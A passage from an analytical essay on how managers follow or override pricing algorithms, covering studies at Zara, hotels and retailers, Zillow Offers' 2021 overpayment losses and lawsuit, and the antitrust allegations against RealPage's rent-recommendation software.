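If *b* is 0.7, a manager who never looks at the software (*w* = 0) will appear to follow 70 percent of every change it recommends.

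An experiment can avoid this by showing recommendations for some decisions, chosen at random, and withholding them for others. The average difference between the two sets is the recommendations' average influence. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer ran a field experiment of roughly this kind at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. They built a model of each salesperson's past pricing and showed him the model's price for a quote, which he could use to adjust his original price. Profit on these quotes was 11 percent higher than in a control condition. This is evidence of influence that does not depend on how many of the model's prices the salespeople accepted.

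### Why staff follow or override

Most evidence on acceptance comes from company records, which lack the baseline but still show when staff override recommendations. At Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, software recommends price cuts for each week of the end-of-season sales, and one manager per country decides. A pilot in two countries in 2008 raised sales revenue by 5.8 percent, but many managers ignored the software once Zara introduced it more widely. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) analysed managers' decisions in 56 countries during the winter sales of 2010. Managers adopted the exact recommended price in 61.0 percent of cases for stores Zara owned and 46.4 percent for franchised stores.

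When managers overrode the software, they often cut a price it had recommended leaving alone. The median recommended cut was zero, while the median cut managers chose was about 20 percent. Before Zara had the software, managers cut a price if the stock seemed likely to outlast the sale, and many kept doing so. But the software was maximising revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. The probability of an override rose by about one percentage point for every additional week the stock would last.

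The evidence is mixed on whether managers accept recommendations more readily when they have more prices to set. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional price category in a product group made managers 2.6 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation. In franchise countries, it made them 1.5 points less likely to do so, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

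Zara raised acceptance by giving managers more information instead of making overrides harder. In 2011 it began displaying the revenue measure that the software was maximising, which had no detectable effect. A year later it added the manager's own result from the same week of the previous year, and acceptance in franchise countries rose by roughly 9.5 percentage points relative to countries where Zara owned the stores. This was not a randomised trial, and managers in the comparison countries had helped to design the changes, so the estimate may be inaccurate. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also acknowledge that managers may already have had the accepted price in mind. The 61 percent therefore measures how often managers and software agreed in the end, and *w* could be anywhere from low to high.

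In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied millions of price recommendations that a revenue-management company sent to nine hotels. Managers could accept a set of recommendations with one click, but to enter a different price they had to open other screens and type it in. When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation 84 percent of the time, and 95 percent of the time if the recommended change was more than 10 percent of the current price.

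A firm that relied on staff to examine large changes most carefully would want the opposite. The researchers attribute this pattern to the manager's limited time. She ignores most small changes and tends to act on the rest at quiet moments, when she can also work out her own price. She notices large changes even on busy days, but then she may only have time to accept the recommended price with a click.

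The hotels also show how much an acceptance rate depends on what one counts. Managers changed the price of a given room and date about once a month, while the recommendation changed four times as often. If each price change responded to one recommendation, managers acted on about a quarter of the recommendations and copied 84 percent of those, or 21 percent of the total. The hotels' acceptance rate would therefore be 21 percent if doing nothing counts as a refusal and 84 percent if it doesn't. RealPage's figure includes days when the manager kept the old rent. If the former employees were thinking only of days when rents changed, that could explain part of the gap between 90 percent and 40 to 50 percent.

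When hotel managers entered their own price, it moved by an average of 0.72 percent for each 1 percent change in the recommendation. This figure may overstate the software's influence, because the manager and the software may have been reacting to the same bookings. It is also biased downward, because managers enter a price mainly when they disagree with the recommendation. Garcia and colleagues therefore modeled the managers' choices to interpret the figure. They estimated that the software exaggerates its recommended changes by a factor of about 1.2, so that a $10 change becomes a recommended change of $12. They inferred this from the prices, not from the code, but the vendor would have a motive, since a larger recommended change is more likely to make a busy manager act.

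### When accepting is the better choice

Staff who override good software often cost their firm money, so a high acceptance rate is not necessarily a sign of negligence. The clearest evidence comes from an American car parts retailer. Its software flagged poorly selling products for removal from the shelves, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of the suggestions. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, worked with the retailer to test whether the buyers had useful information that the software lacked. The buyers kept overriding the software as usual, but the retailer ignored their overrides in a random selection of stores. The trial ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

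The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall, but raised it by more than 23 percent for products that were new to the market. New parts have little sales history for a model to learn from, while buyers could ask their contacts at parts manufacturers how the products were selling. The overall effect was negative because most car parts are not new. The retailer would do better to accept every recommendation than to allow overrides on all products, and better still to allow them only on new ones.

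RealPage requires managers to justify an override by something the model can't account for, which is the kind of knowledge that made the buyers' overrides valuable. But the rule would also discourage a manager who correctly thinks the model is wrong but can't name a specific fact it missed.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, found a similar split at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Zalando's algorithm sets prices by default and managers can step in to lower them, so the arrangement is closer to auto-accept than to a morning review. In the first experiment, the researchers predicted which half of the managers' interventions would do worst and blocked a random share of that half for 15 days. Prices on the affected products rose by 30 percent and revenue fell by 60 percent, yet profit rose by 237 percent. In a second experiment,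 with about 650,000 products, they blocked interventions regardless of how well they expected them to do. This had no significant effect on overall profit, because blocking the interventions expected to do well reduced profit. Both experiments lasted about two weeks, so they may not fully reflect what Zalando later earned or lost on clothes that went unsold without the price cut.

Human judgement looks better in other settings. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared investment advice from AI alone with advice that humans and AI produced together at a large European savings bank, and found evidence against the worry that humans would override the AI inefficiently.

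Garcia and colleagues used their model to estimate what would happen if the hotels' software set every price itself. Compared with never changing prices, the managers reduced the expected loss from wrong prices by only 1 to 2 percent, and full automation would reduce it by 4 to 36 percent, depending on the hotel. About 80 percent of the benefit would come from changing prices more often. This is a simulation, not a trial, but it suggests that the managers' main weakness was lack of time, since the researchers also found that the managers had access to potentially very precise information and rarely used it.

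These studies measure profit at one firm, so they don't settle whether acceptance is good for renters or for a market where competitors follow the same software. They do make it unsurprising that a sensible manager would accept most of what good software recommends. Suppose the recommended rents have a typical error of 5 percent, the manager's own estimates have a typical error of 10 percent, and the errors are independent. The most accurate combination gives the recommendation a weight of

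*w* = 10² / (5² + 10²) = 0.8,

and has a typical error of about 4.5 percent. Adopting the recommendation outright gives 5 percent. For half a percentage point of accuracy, it may not be worth her while to work out a separate figure for every apartment.

Suppose the software also has a shared error that makes every recommendation 4 percent too high. Its typical error on one apartment rises to about 6.4 percent (the square root of 5² + 4²), which is still better than her 10 percent, so she is right to prefer it for any single rent. But if she accepts its recommendations for 1,000 apartments with rents of about $2,000, the shared error adds $80,000 a month to the total. If she had used her own estimates instead, and their errors were independent across apartments, her total would typically have been off by only about $6,000. Human errors can also be shared, as they were at Zara, where managers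 in many countries cut prices to clear stock.

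## How Zillow Offers overpaid for thousands of homes

Zillow's investors allege that in 2021 managers raised thousands of offers above the prices calculated by the pricing model and the company's own analysts, because they wanted to buy more homes. If they are right, much of the loss at Zillow Offers came from the same human error, repeated across those offers. Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Much of the inside detail comes from a lawsuit that the two sides agreed to settle in October 2026, so no court has decided between these accounts.

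Zillow started buying homes in April 2018, in Las Vegas and Phoenix. Until then it had earned most of its revenue by selling advertising to estate agents, and that business was slowing. Rich Barton, a co-founder, returned as chief executive in February 2019 and set a goal of buying and selling 5,000 homes a month, for revenue of $20 billion a year. The whole company's revenue in 2018 was $1.3 billion. Barton planned to make money by charging sellers a fee and selling mortgages and title insurance alongside, rather than from the difference between the purchase and resale prices. Zillow would also lower its cost per home by handling more of them, so the plan depended on buying a great many homes.

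### From the Zestimate to the final offer

The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which the investor Jeremy Jaeger brought on behalf of Zillow's shareholders, describes how the company traditionally priced a home. Suppose the Zestimate for a house is $400,000. An analyst looks at the house's details and adjusts the figure, perhaps because the house is on a busy road. Further models estimate how long the house will take to sell and how much its value will change by then. The result is the price at which Zillow expects to resell the house, and this becomes the initial offer. If the owner is interested, Zillow sends a team to inspect the house and subtracts the cost of repairs. With illustrative amounts, and leaving out Zillow's fee:

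| Step | Change | Price so far |
|---|---|---|
| Zestimate of current value | | $400,000 |
| Analyst's adjustment | −$6,000 | $394,000 |
| Forecast growth of 3 percent before resale | +$11,820 | $405,820 (initial offer) |
| Repairs found at inspection | −$9,000 | $396,820 (final offer) |

The owner could then choose a closing date between 7 and 90 days away. After closing, Zillow had to renovate the house and find a buyer, so home prices could change over the months between the offer and the resale.

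The analyst and the inspector each add information about one house, so if the analyst misses the busy road, Zillow overpays only for that house. An error in the growth forecast affects offers on other houses too. If prices grow by 1 percent instead of the forecast 3, Zillow will have offered nearly $8,000 too much for this house and made a similar mistake on the others.

### The push for volume

On 25 February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets. An owner could look up the Zestimate for her home and ask Zillow to buy at that price, subject to the inspection. By June these offers covered about 900,000 homes in 23 markets. Zillow presented the change as proof of its confidence in the Zestimate, but the change also made the estimate's mistakes easier for owners to find. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percent, as assumed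 earlier, about 2.3 percent of homes have a Zestimate at least 10 percent too high. Among 900,000 homes, that is around 20,000, or twice as many as Zillow bought in its busiest quarter. The real number was probably smaller, since Zillow chose which homes were eligible and presumably left out those that were hard to price.

At that point, Zillow's offers were too low. House prices were rising faster than its models had predicted, so many owners could do better elsewhere, and the homes Zillow did buy resold for more than it had expected. It bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter, fewer than planned. The homes it sold returned 5.49 percent before interest, far above its target range of -2 to 2 percent. But Zillow's managers saw that they were losing sellers to Opendoor, which had started the iBuyer business in 2014 and still led it. Joshua Swift, the senior vice president in charge of Zillow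 Offers, called the situation "code red" in a meeting, according to a participant who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

That spring Zillow launched an effort to buy more homes and called it Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up. Employees received water bottles that looked like ketchup bottles. In June the company also introduced a new version of the Zestimate that used a neural network and responded faster to the market. Purchases roughly doubled in the second quarter and more than doubled again in the third:

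| Quarter of 2021 | Homes bought | Homes sold | Homes held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,856 | 1,965 | 1,422 |
| Second | 3,805 | 2,086 | 3,142 |
| Third | 9,680 | 3,032 | about 9,790 |

On 5 August Zillow told shareholders that the record purchases reflected progress in its pricing models, and Barton said the company was back on track for 5,000 homes a month. The homes sold in the second quarter had returned 5.76 percent before interest, so the reported figures still looked very good, but Zillow had bought most of those homes months earlier.

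In October, analysts at the bank RBC noticed that Zillow was cutting its asking prices in Phoenix and concluded that it had overpaid for many homes there. On 18 October Zillow confirmed that it would sign no new contracts until the end of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later, KeyBanc, another bank, reported that Zillow was listing 66 percent of its homes for less than it had paid, at an average discount of 4.5 percent. In Phoenix the share was 93 percent. On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It still had to honour the contracts it had signed, and bought another 8,594 homes in the fourth quarter.

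### How much Zillow lost

The $304 million write-down covered the approximately 9,790 homes that Zillow owned on 30 September, or roughly $31,000 per home. The investors' complaint cites a Bloomberg report that Zillow was seeking about $2.8 billion from investors for 7,000 homes, or $400,000 each. Adding back the $31,000 gives an average cost of about $431,000, so Zillow wrote off around 7 percent of what it had spent. Zillow also forecast a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. That is $28,000 to $31,000 for each of the 8,594 homes it went on to buy, almost the same as the earlier write-down per home.

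The write-down is an imperfect measure of overpayment because it counts expected losses on some homes but not expected gains on others. American accounting rules require a company to value inventory at the lower of its cost and what it expects to receive after selling costs. If Zillow expected to lose $30,000 on one house and gain $30,000 on another, it had to record the loss at once but could not record the gain until it sold the second house. Even a pricing system that broke even on average would therefore produce write-downs. If its errors were normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*, the expected write-down per home would be *s*/√(2π), or about 0.4*s*. For *s* = 5 percent, this is 2 percent, or $8,000 on a $400,000 home and $78 million on 9,790 such homes. The real charge was nearly four times as large, so the accounting asymmetry cannot account for most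 of it.

The write-down also depended on Zillow's forecast of what the homes would sell for, which it made when it was about to sell thousands of them and leave the market. A buyer who knows the seller is leaving may offer less. The figure includes any fall in the homes' value after Zillow bought them, which it could not have avoided by making reasonable offers.

In the first nine months of 2021, the Homes segment lost $539 million before tax, $422 million of it in the third quarter. Without the write-down, the third-quarter loss would have been about $117 million. The segment lost about as much in the first half of the year, even though each home was making money by a measure that left out interest and much of the cost of running the business. The full-year loss was $881 million, so the fourth quarter must have added about $342 million. The $304 million write-down was about a third of the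 segment's loss for the year.

### Forecast error

Barton told investors that Zillow had been "unable to accurately forecast future home prices", according to the complaint. In 2021, the company's offers were too low in the spring, when prices accelerated, and too high in the summer, when they slowed. A model that assumes recent growth will continue makes both mistakes.

A firm using such a model can lose money even while house prices are rising. Suppose prices have been rising by 1.5 percent a month, and Zillow expects to resell a house in five months. At that rate, the house will be worth 7.7 percent more when it is sold, but only 2.5 percent more if growth slows to half a percent a month. If Zillow had based its offer on the faster growth, it would lose about 5 percent of the price.

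The Ninth Circuit's *Memorandum* (2025), a federal appeals court's ruling in the shareholders' case, quotes Zillow as saying its error rate was "far more volatile" than it had expected. That supports Barton's broader claim that the business was too risky, but it doesn't quite explain why this particular summer went wrong. Zillow controlled how heavily it bet on the forecast, and it had just raised its purchases from 1,856 homes in the first quarter to 9,680, about five times as many. At $400,000 per home, that increased a 6 percent loss from about $45 million to $232 million.

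### Project Ketchup and the overlays

The shareholders' lawyers interviewed unnamed former employees, including a senior data scientist who worked on forecasts of how many homes Zillow would buy. He said that around the end of May 2021, the company began adding a percentage, which the shareholders call an overlay, to the price in the analysts' spreadsheet. By his account, the overlay raised offers by about 4 percent on average at first, and by 7 to 8 percent after further increases up to July. He said Zillow did not change the algorithm itself. When he asked a superior whether the company might be overpaying, the superior replied that it was willing to take more risk. The Wall Street Journal's sources gave a somewhat lower figure for the overlay, of up to 7 percent.

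An analyst who priced homes in the western United States described the process differently. He said that from about March, the spreadsheet added an amount to his price after he had finished his calculation. He could change the other entries but not this one. The addition was around $10,000 at first, but it was $75,000 on a house he had priced at $800,000, and he once saw $100,000. The share of offers with an addition rose from about a tenth at first to 90 percent by September. When he later reviewed homes that had failed to sell, he always concluded that they would have sold at his price.

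He had an incentive to see it that way, because Zillow judged him partly on the accuracy of his valuations and the additions made them look worse. Hindsight also makes it easy to conclude in October that a price set in July was too high. But analysts also complained about the additions in the company's messaging system, and the machine-learning team replied that the additions were correct.

The analyst believed that the additions reflected where the machine-learning team expected home values to be in 60 to 90 days, although he could not give a specific basis for this. If he was right, some of the added money came from another forecast, which was used to override human analysts. If the data scientist was right, managers chose to pay more than both the model's and the analysts' estimates of what the homes were worth. To the extent that managers chose these additions and the additions caused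 the loss, managers overrode a model, and it would be wrong to present Zillow Offers simply as a firm that trusted its software too much.

Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, explains that the company manually adjusted its pricing algorithms to make them more accurate, so that it would not offer too little while prices were rising quickly. When the market cooled in the summer, the adjustments "began to overshoot the mark" and purchase prices ended up above resale prices. Zillow and its investors therefore agree that the company raised its offers by hand and ended up paying too much. They disagree about whether it was trying to correct the model or to buy market share. It could have been doing both, since the model's estimates were too low in the spring.

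The reported figures allow a rough test of how much the overlays mattered. Homes sold in the second quarter returned 5.76 percent, and Zillow had bought most of them before the larger overlays began. What it paid for them was about 87 percent of what it resold them for, so an overlay of 7 to 8 percent would have reduced the return by about 6 to 7 points. In November Zillow expected to lose 5 to 7 percent on its homes. If the effects simply add up, we can fill in the two combinations that did not occur:

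| Return on the homes | Prices keep rising as in spring | Prices slow as they did |
|---|---|---|
| No overlays | +5.8 percent | −1 to +2 percent |
| Overlays of 7 to 8 percent | −1 to 0 percent | −5 to −7 percent |

On these numbers, neither the overlays nor the slowdown alone would have taken Zillow outside its target range. The overlays would have used up the unwanted profit and brought the homes close to breakeven, as the company intended, if the market had not slowed. That profit would also have been enough to absorb the slowdown if there had been no overlays. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, told investors in May and again in August that much of the high returns came from a strong housing market and would not last. If the overlays were as large as the data scientist remembered, Zillow was by then giving sellers a profit that it expected to disappear.

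The calculation shows how both sides could be partly right, but it is weak evidence. The size of the overlays comes from one unnamed man's memory of a national average, and the expected loss also includes the effects of slow renovations and of closing the business. Without the overlays, Zillow would have bought fewer homes, and from different owners, so the overlays could have raised the total loss even where the table shows a small effect per home.

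### Renovation delays

In its October announcement, Zillow blamed shortages of labour and materials across the economy. Former employees said the company had created much of the shortage itself. In the spring of 2021 it cut contractors' pay by about 20 percent, and in some markets it reduced average spending on a renovation from between $8,000 and $10,000 to about $4,500. One contractor told Business Insider that Redfin, another iBuyer, paid $2.25 a foot for painting while Zillow paid $1.35. Contractors began refusing work just as Zillow had more of it to offer. In one south-eastern market, about 300 homes were usually awaiting or undergoing renovation. By June some 700 were waiting, and by September about 1,000.

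The delays cost money, but not enough to explain the write-down. Estimates of the cost of holding an empty house ranged from $100 to $300 a day. One employee said the company used a figure of $225. At that rate, a house would have to sit for about 138 days longer than planned for Zillow to lose $31,000 on it. Holding all of Zillow's homes for an extra month would cost about $66 million. These costs also mostly appear elsewhere in the accounts, because a write-down is based on what a home is expected to sell for, not the cost of keeping it empty.

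Delay mattered more because it lengthened the period the forecast had to cover. A house that Zillow priced for resale in August and sold in November had three more months in which prices could fall short of the forecast. Cheaper renovations may also have made homes harder to sell. Because of the backlog, sales lagged far behind purchases, and revenue for the quarter was $1.2 billion instead of the $1.45 billion Zillow had predicted.

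Former employees said that by the summer Zillow was also often waiving some or all of the deduction for renovation. In the example above, that would raise the final offer by as much as $9,000, or about 2 percent, without showing up as an overlay.

### Which owners accepted

In February 2021 Stan Humphries, Zillow's chief analytics officer, gave some evidence on television that the company's offers were accurate. He said that when owners declined an offer and sold in the usual way, the sale price was within 1 percent of Zillow's offer. In March Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, said the difference was about a basis point, or a hundredth of a percent. That figure must have been an average, since no method prices individual homes that closely.

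An average over declined offers tells us little about the homes Zillow bought. Suppose 100 owners ask for an offer, and 80 of them are only curious and would never sell to Zillow. The other 20 accept if the offer is higher than their own estimate of the home's value. The offers have no shared error, and both sides' estimates have an independent typical error of 5 percent. By the earlier calculation of adverse selection, ten owners accept and Zillow overpays them by 2.8 percent on average. The ten who refuse have received offers that are 2.8 percent too low, while the offers to the 80 curious owners are right on average. Across all 90 declined offers, the average error is

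(10 × −2.8 + 80 × 0) / 90 ≈ −0.3 percent.

Zillow could then have correctly announced that declined homes sold within 1 percent of its offers, while it overpaid by almost 3 percent for every home it bought. In reality, too, about one in ten owners accepted Zillow's offer, so the many who would have declined anyway could easily have hidden the overpayment.

Humphries and Wacksman were also describing offers that Zillow had made before the overlays reached their full size. According to the data scientist, managers later found that Zillow had been significantly underpricing homes during the first four months of 2021, when the two men made their claims. The declined offers they had in mind may have come from before then. Either way, the check did not reveal an error that the company recognised within weeks.

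Selection by sellers was probably not the main cause of the loss, because Zillow also faced it in early 2021 and still made money on each home. But the overlays would have changed its effect. In the earlier example with fully informed owners, half accepted and the firm overpaid them by 4.0 percent. With every offer 7 percent higher, 92 percent accept and the firm overpays by 7.8 percent. The overpayment per home rises by less than the overlay because the firm now also buys homes it had not overvalued. But it buys almost twice as many homes, so the total overpayment is about 3.6 times as large. Zillow would have seen a sharp rise in the share of sellers who accepted, and in August it reported "strong customer demand".

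Zillow was also expanding in a fast market, when Buchak and colleagues thought iBuyers should buy less. But their data end before 2021, so they could not test whether the homes Zillow bought that year were worse than they looked.

### Opendoor and Offerpad

Other iBuyers faced the same slowdown. In the third quarter of 2021, Opendoor bought about 15,000 homes, well above Zillow's total, and earned a gross profit of about 9 percent of revenue. Offerpad, a smaller competitor, earned about 10 percent. Neither took a write-down close to Zillow's. This is fairly good evidence that the market alone did not cause Zillow's loss, because a slowdown severe enough to do that should have hurt Opendoor badly too.

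The two companies are hard to compare directly, though. Opendoor mostly sold homes that quarter that it had bought in the spring, and Zillow's sales of spring purchases had also looked healthy until the write-down. The companies also divided their purchases differently among cities, and Opendoor had more experience and had kept better relations with contractors. When house prices fell in 2022, Opendoor wrote down its own homes by more than $500 million in a single quarter. Barton's view that iBuying involved more price risk than he wanted to take therefore looks more reasonable now than it did in November 2021, even if Zillow's choices that summer had made its own exposure much worse.

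### The shareholders' lawsuit

Overpaying for houses is not illegal, but the shareholders in *Jaeger v. Zillow* claimed that Zillow and three executives, Barton, Parker and Wacksman, had misled them in August and September 2021. The executives had credited the growth in purchases to better pricing models and strong demand without mentioning the overlays, and had described the renovation savings as durable. Zillow's closing share price fell from about $106 on 29 October 2021 to about $66 on 3 November, the day after the company announced it would close Zillow Offers.

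For years, the main dispute in the case was whether all the shareholders who bought in that period could sue together as a class. The *Order* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington allowed them to. It repeats the complaint's allegation that managers raised offers by as much as 7 percent but does not find it true.

Zillow based its appeal on the share price. Its shares had barely moved when the executives made their statements, so the shareholders had to claim that the statements had kept the price from falling. They used the drop in November to estimate how far the price would have fallen in August if the executives had told the truth. Zillow replied that it had not mentioned manual adjustments or cheaper renovations in its November announcements, so the drop could not show how investors would have reacted to hearing about them. It also argued that most of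 the drop came from the closure of a major business, which it had not yet decided on in August.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal on 26 September 2025. The judges thought it was enough that the announcements had revealed how serious Zillow's pricing problems were, and that this suggested its earlier statements might have hidden them. But if, as Zillow argued, the November announcements did not mention the overlays, then the explanation it gave when it closed the business left out something that its lawyers later acknowledged had pushed purchase prices above resale prices.

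In July 2026 a judge scheduled the trial for September 2027 (Beck, 2026, *Judge Sets 2027 Trial For Zillow Home-Flipping Investor Suit*). On 5 October the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal, and on 28 October Zillow said it would pay $212.5 million in cash to settle (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*, Reuters). Zillow admitted no wrongdoing and expected insurance to cover about $48 million of the payment, Stempel reported. The settlement still needed the court's approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). If the court approves it, Zillow's managers will not have to explain under oath at a trial how they chose the overlays.

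## Daily rent recommendations, rents and antitrust claims

Zillow's overpayments appeared in its own accounts, so its managers could eventually add them up. RealPage's software advises many competing landlords. If it pushes rents up, renters bear most of the cost, and no single landlord's accounts show the total. The Department of Justice alleges that the software pushed rents up by using competitors' data and discouraging rent cuts. The most thorough study of the question gives the allegation some support, but also finds that landlords with such software cut rents faster than others in a recession.

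### How the software calculates a rent

The department's complaint contains the most detailed public account of the calculation, though RealPage rejects the department's conclusions. Landlords use AI Revenue Management or YieldStar to price about 3 million apartments, but RealPage has data on more than 16 million, because landlords who use its other products also agree to share their data. The data include the rents tenants pay after discounts, the dates leases end and the number of applicants. Public listings show only the asking rents of vacant apartments.

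Three or four times a year, RealPage fits the models behind AI Revenue Management to this pooled data. The models predict, for example, how likely a tenant is to renew. RealPage then uses the same fitted models for landlords across the country, so a mistake in the models could affect many landlords at once.

Each night, the software recommends a rent for every floor plan. Suppose a building's two-bedroom apartments rent for $1,800. The software selects peer properties, usually nearby buildings with similar floor plans and rents, and calculates the group's lowest and highest rents from their signed leases, after some smoothing. Say these are $1,600 and $2,000. It also forecasts how many of the building's two-bedroom apartments will become vacant and how many people will apply for them. If actual leasing differs from the forecast, it recommends changing the rent.

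The software may recommend a change even when leasing is exactly on track. If the peers' rents rise to between $1,650 and $2,060, a building that was at the midpoint of the old range would have to charge $1,855 to stay at the midpoint, so the software recommends an increase. One landlord's increase can therefore raise the recommendations for its competitors, and their increases then count as market evidence for the first landlord's next recommendation. A YieldStar customer told RealPage that it had raised rents by more than 25 percent in eleven months and had brought its competitors' rents up too.

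The software calculates how far to move the rent by estimating a demand curve, which gives the number of leases the building could expect at each possible rent. It uses leases from the building itself, from its peers, and often from a "surrogate", a similar building whose data makes up for a lack of past data. One of the largest American landlords uses surrogates at over 80 percent of its properties. If two competing buildings share most of their surrogates, their demand curves and recommended rents will be similar.

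Once the property manager sets a rent for the floor plan, the software turns it into a table of prices for each apartment, one for each combination of move-in date and lease length. It adjusts these prices for features such as a good view, how long the apartment has been empty, and when the new lease would end.

In an FAQ quoted by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, RealPage claims that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents. According to the FAQ, the software uses pooled, anonymous rents to help estimate how strongly demand responds to price. In both accounts, then, other landlords' data enters the demand curve. The accounts differ on how much that data matters, which is hard to judge without the code.

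### Features that favour higher rents

RealPage also built in rules, which it calls guardrails, that can change the model's recommendation. The department alleges that these rules mostly change it in one direction.

The software never recommends a rent below the lowest among a building's peers. The highest peer rent is only a soft ceiling, which the software can exceed. The choice of peers therefore strongly affects its recommendations. One client asked why its building had peers more than 100 miles away when suitable ones existed within five miles. RealPage replied that without the distant buildings, the client's building would be at the top of its market, which would make it harder for the software to recommend increases.

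Another rule, revenue protection, applies when the software predicts that a building cannot reach its target number of leases. Suppose a landlord wants to fill 10 apartments. The software predicts 8 renters at $1,900, 9 at $1,650, and no tenth renter at any rent above the floor of $1,600. It then lowers the target and picks the rent that brings in the most money. Eight leases at $1,900 bring in $15,200 a month, while nine at $1,650 bring in $14,850, so it recommends $1,900 and leaves two apartments empty. Landlords could not turn this rule off. In June 2023, one landlord complained that something in the model must be broken, because the software was barely lowering rents even though the landlord had many apartments to fill in the busy season.

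Under the "governor," the software recommends today's best rent if the model calculates that it will bring in more revenue than yesterday's, and the average of recent rents if it will bring in less. Suppose the best rent varies randomly around $1,800 with a standard deviation of 2 percent, and the recent average is also $1,800. If the software passes on every increase and replaces every decrease with the average, its recommendations will be 0.8 percent too high on average, or about $14, because the decreases no longer cancel the increases. The same arithmetic applies to Zillow's write-downs, which counted expected losses but not expected gains.

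Once a floor plan reaches its target occupancy, the software goes into sold-out mode and recommends the highest rent that any peer charges. Until 2022, it recommended 95 percent of the highest rent recently achieved for that floor plan.

Lease-expiration pricing adjusts the rent for an individual apartment according to when the lease would end. If many leases will end next June, a twelve-month lease signed this June would add another, so the software raises its price relative to leases of eleven or thirteen months. It never lowers the price of a lease that would end when few others do. With an option called market seasonality, the software also counts leases that are about to end at competing buildings. One of the largest landlords used this option at 98 percent of its properties. The lease-expiration adjustment still applies when a manager overrides the recommendation. If she enters $1,800,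 a renter who wants a year's lease might be quoted $1,830.

A landlord with no interest in coordination could want some of these features. Twenty apartments that fall empty in the same month are harder to fill than two, so it makes sense to spread out lease end dates. But discounts on leases that end in quiet months would also help, and the software didn't offer them. The department treats landlords' complaints as evidence that the software held rents above what suited an individual landlord, but the complaints could equally come from owners who cared about full buildings and had bought software that maximises revenue.

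### What happened to rents

Rent software could raise rents without any coordination between landlords, by helping them notice rising demand sooner. A landlord who is slow to notice changes in demand charges too little when it rises and too much when it falls. *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, from the apartment trade association AAMD, argues that landlords want to avoid both mistakes, since a day's rent on an empty apartment is lost for good. It adds that the software recommends lower rents when apartments stay vacant longer. The association's members have an obvious interest in this argument, but researchers can test it by checking whether landlords with the software cut rents sooner in a falling market than landlords without it.

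Calder-Wang and Kim tested this with yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019, their data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. No public list of software users existed, so they compiled one from archived industry surveys, press releases and companies' social media pages. In 2019, about 34 percent of the apartments had pricing software, nearly all of it YieldStar or a competing product, Lease Rent Options (LRO). RealPage bought LRO in December 2017.

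They worked out what they should see if the software only helps landlords respond to demand, and what they should see if it sets rents to maximise its users' combined profit:

| Comparison | Faster response to demand | Pricing as a group | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users against non-users in a recession | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Lower rents, fuller buildings (2008–2010) |
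| Users against non-users in a recovery | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings (2014–2016) |
| Users with many other users nearby against users with few | Rents and occupancy move the same way | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |

The recession result is strong evidence that the software made rents more responsive. Calder-Wang and Kim compared buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area, and the pattern held when they predicted each building's use of the software from what its management company's competitors were doing in other cities. Both explanations predict the recovery result, so it can't distinguish between them. A critic who looked only at the rising rents of 2014 to 2016 might wrongly take them as proof of collusion.

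The comparison between neighbourhoods suggests group pricing. Where more landlords used the software, rents were higher and buildings were emptier. Strong local demand might explain the higher rents, but it should also have filled the buildings. The effect also appeared only among users of the same product. YieldStar users didn't charge significantly more when the neighbourhood had more LRO users. The researchers acknowledge that higher costs in neighbourhoods with many users could still produce the same pattern.

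They therefore built a model of where renters choose to live in ten cities, including Seattle, Atlanta and Los Angeles, and used it to compare two theories of how landlords set rents. Each landlord maximises

own profit + *τ* × (profits of other landlords with the same software).

If *τ* (tau) is 0, the landlord considers only the profits from its own buildings, and if it is 1, the landlord gives other users' profits the same weight as its own. Each value implies a markup for every building, and subtracting that markup from the rent gives an implied cost. If the assumed *τ* is right, the implied costs should be unrelated to factors that affect markups but not costs. Before RealPage bought LRO, *τ* = 1 fitted better than *τ* = 0 among YieldStar users and, separately, among LRO users. There was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. The result for the combined company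 after the purchase was inconclusive, perhaps because RealPage kept the products separate.

Calder-Wang and Kim use "coordination" to mean only that rents look as if users were maximising their combined profit. They didn't have access to the algorithm and make no claim about an agreement. Their test also chooses the better of two theories, and another might fit better than both. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) consider one alternative, that landlords who know more about the market may set different rents even when each pursues only its own profit. They try to separate this information effect from collusion.

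A PYMNTS article based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol suggests an innocent reason for some of the empty apartments. A landlord who rents an apartment today gives up the chance to rent it next week for more, so keeping a few apartments free in case demand is strong can be profitable. This could explain why users have more vacancies than non-users in a recovery, but it is less clear why the effect would grow with the number of neighbours who use the same product.

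### The cost to renters

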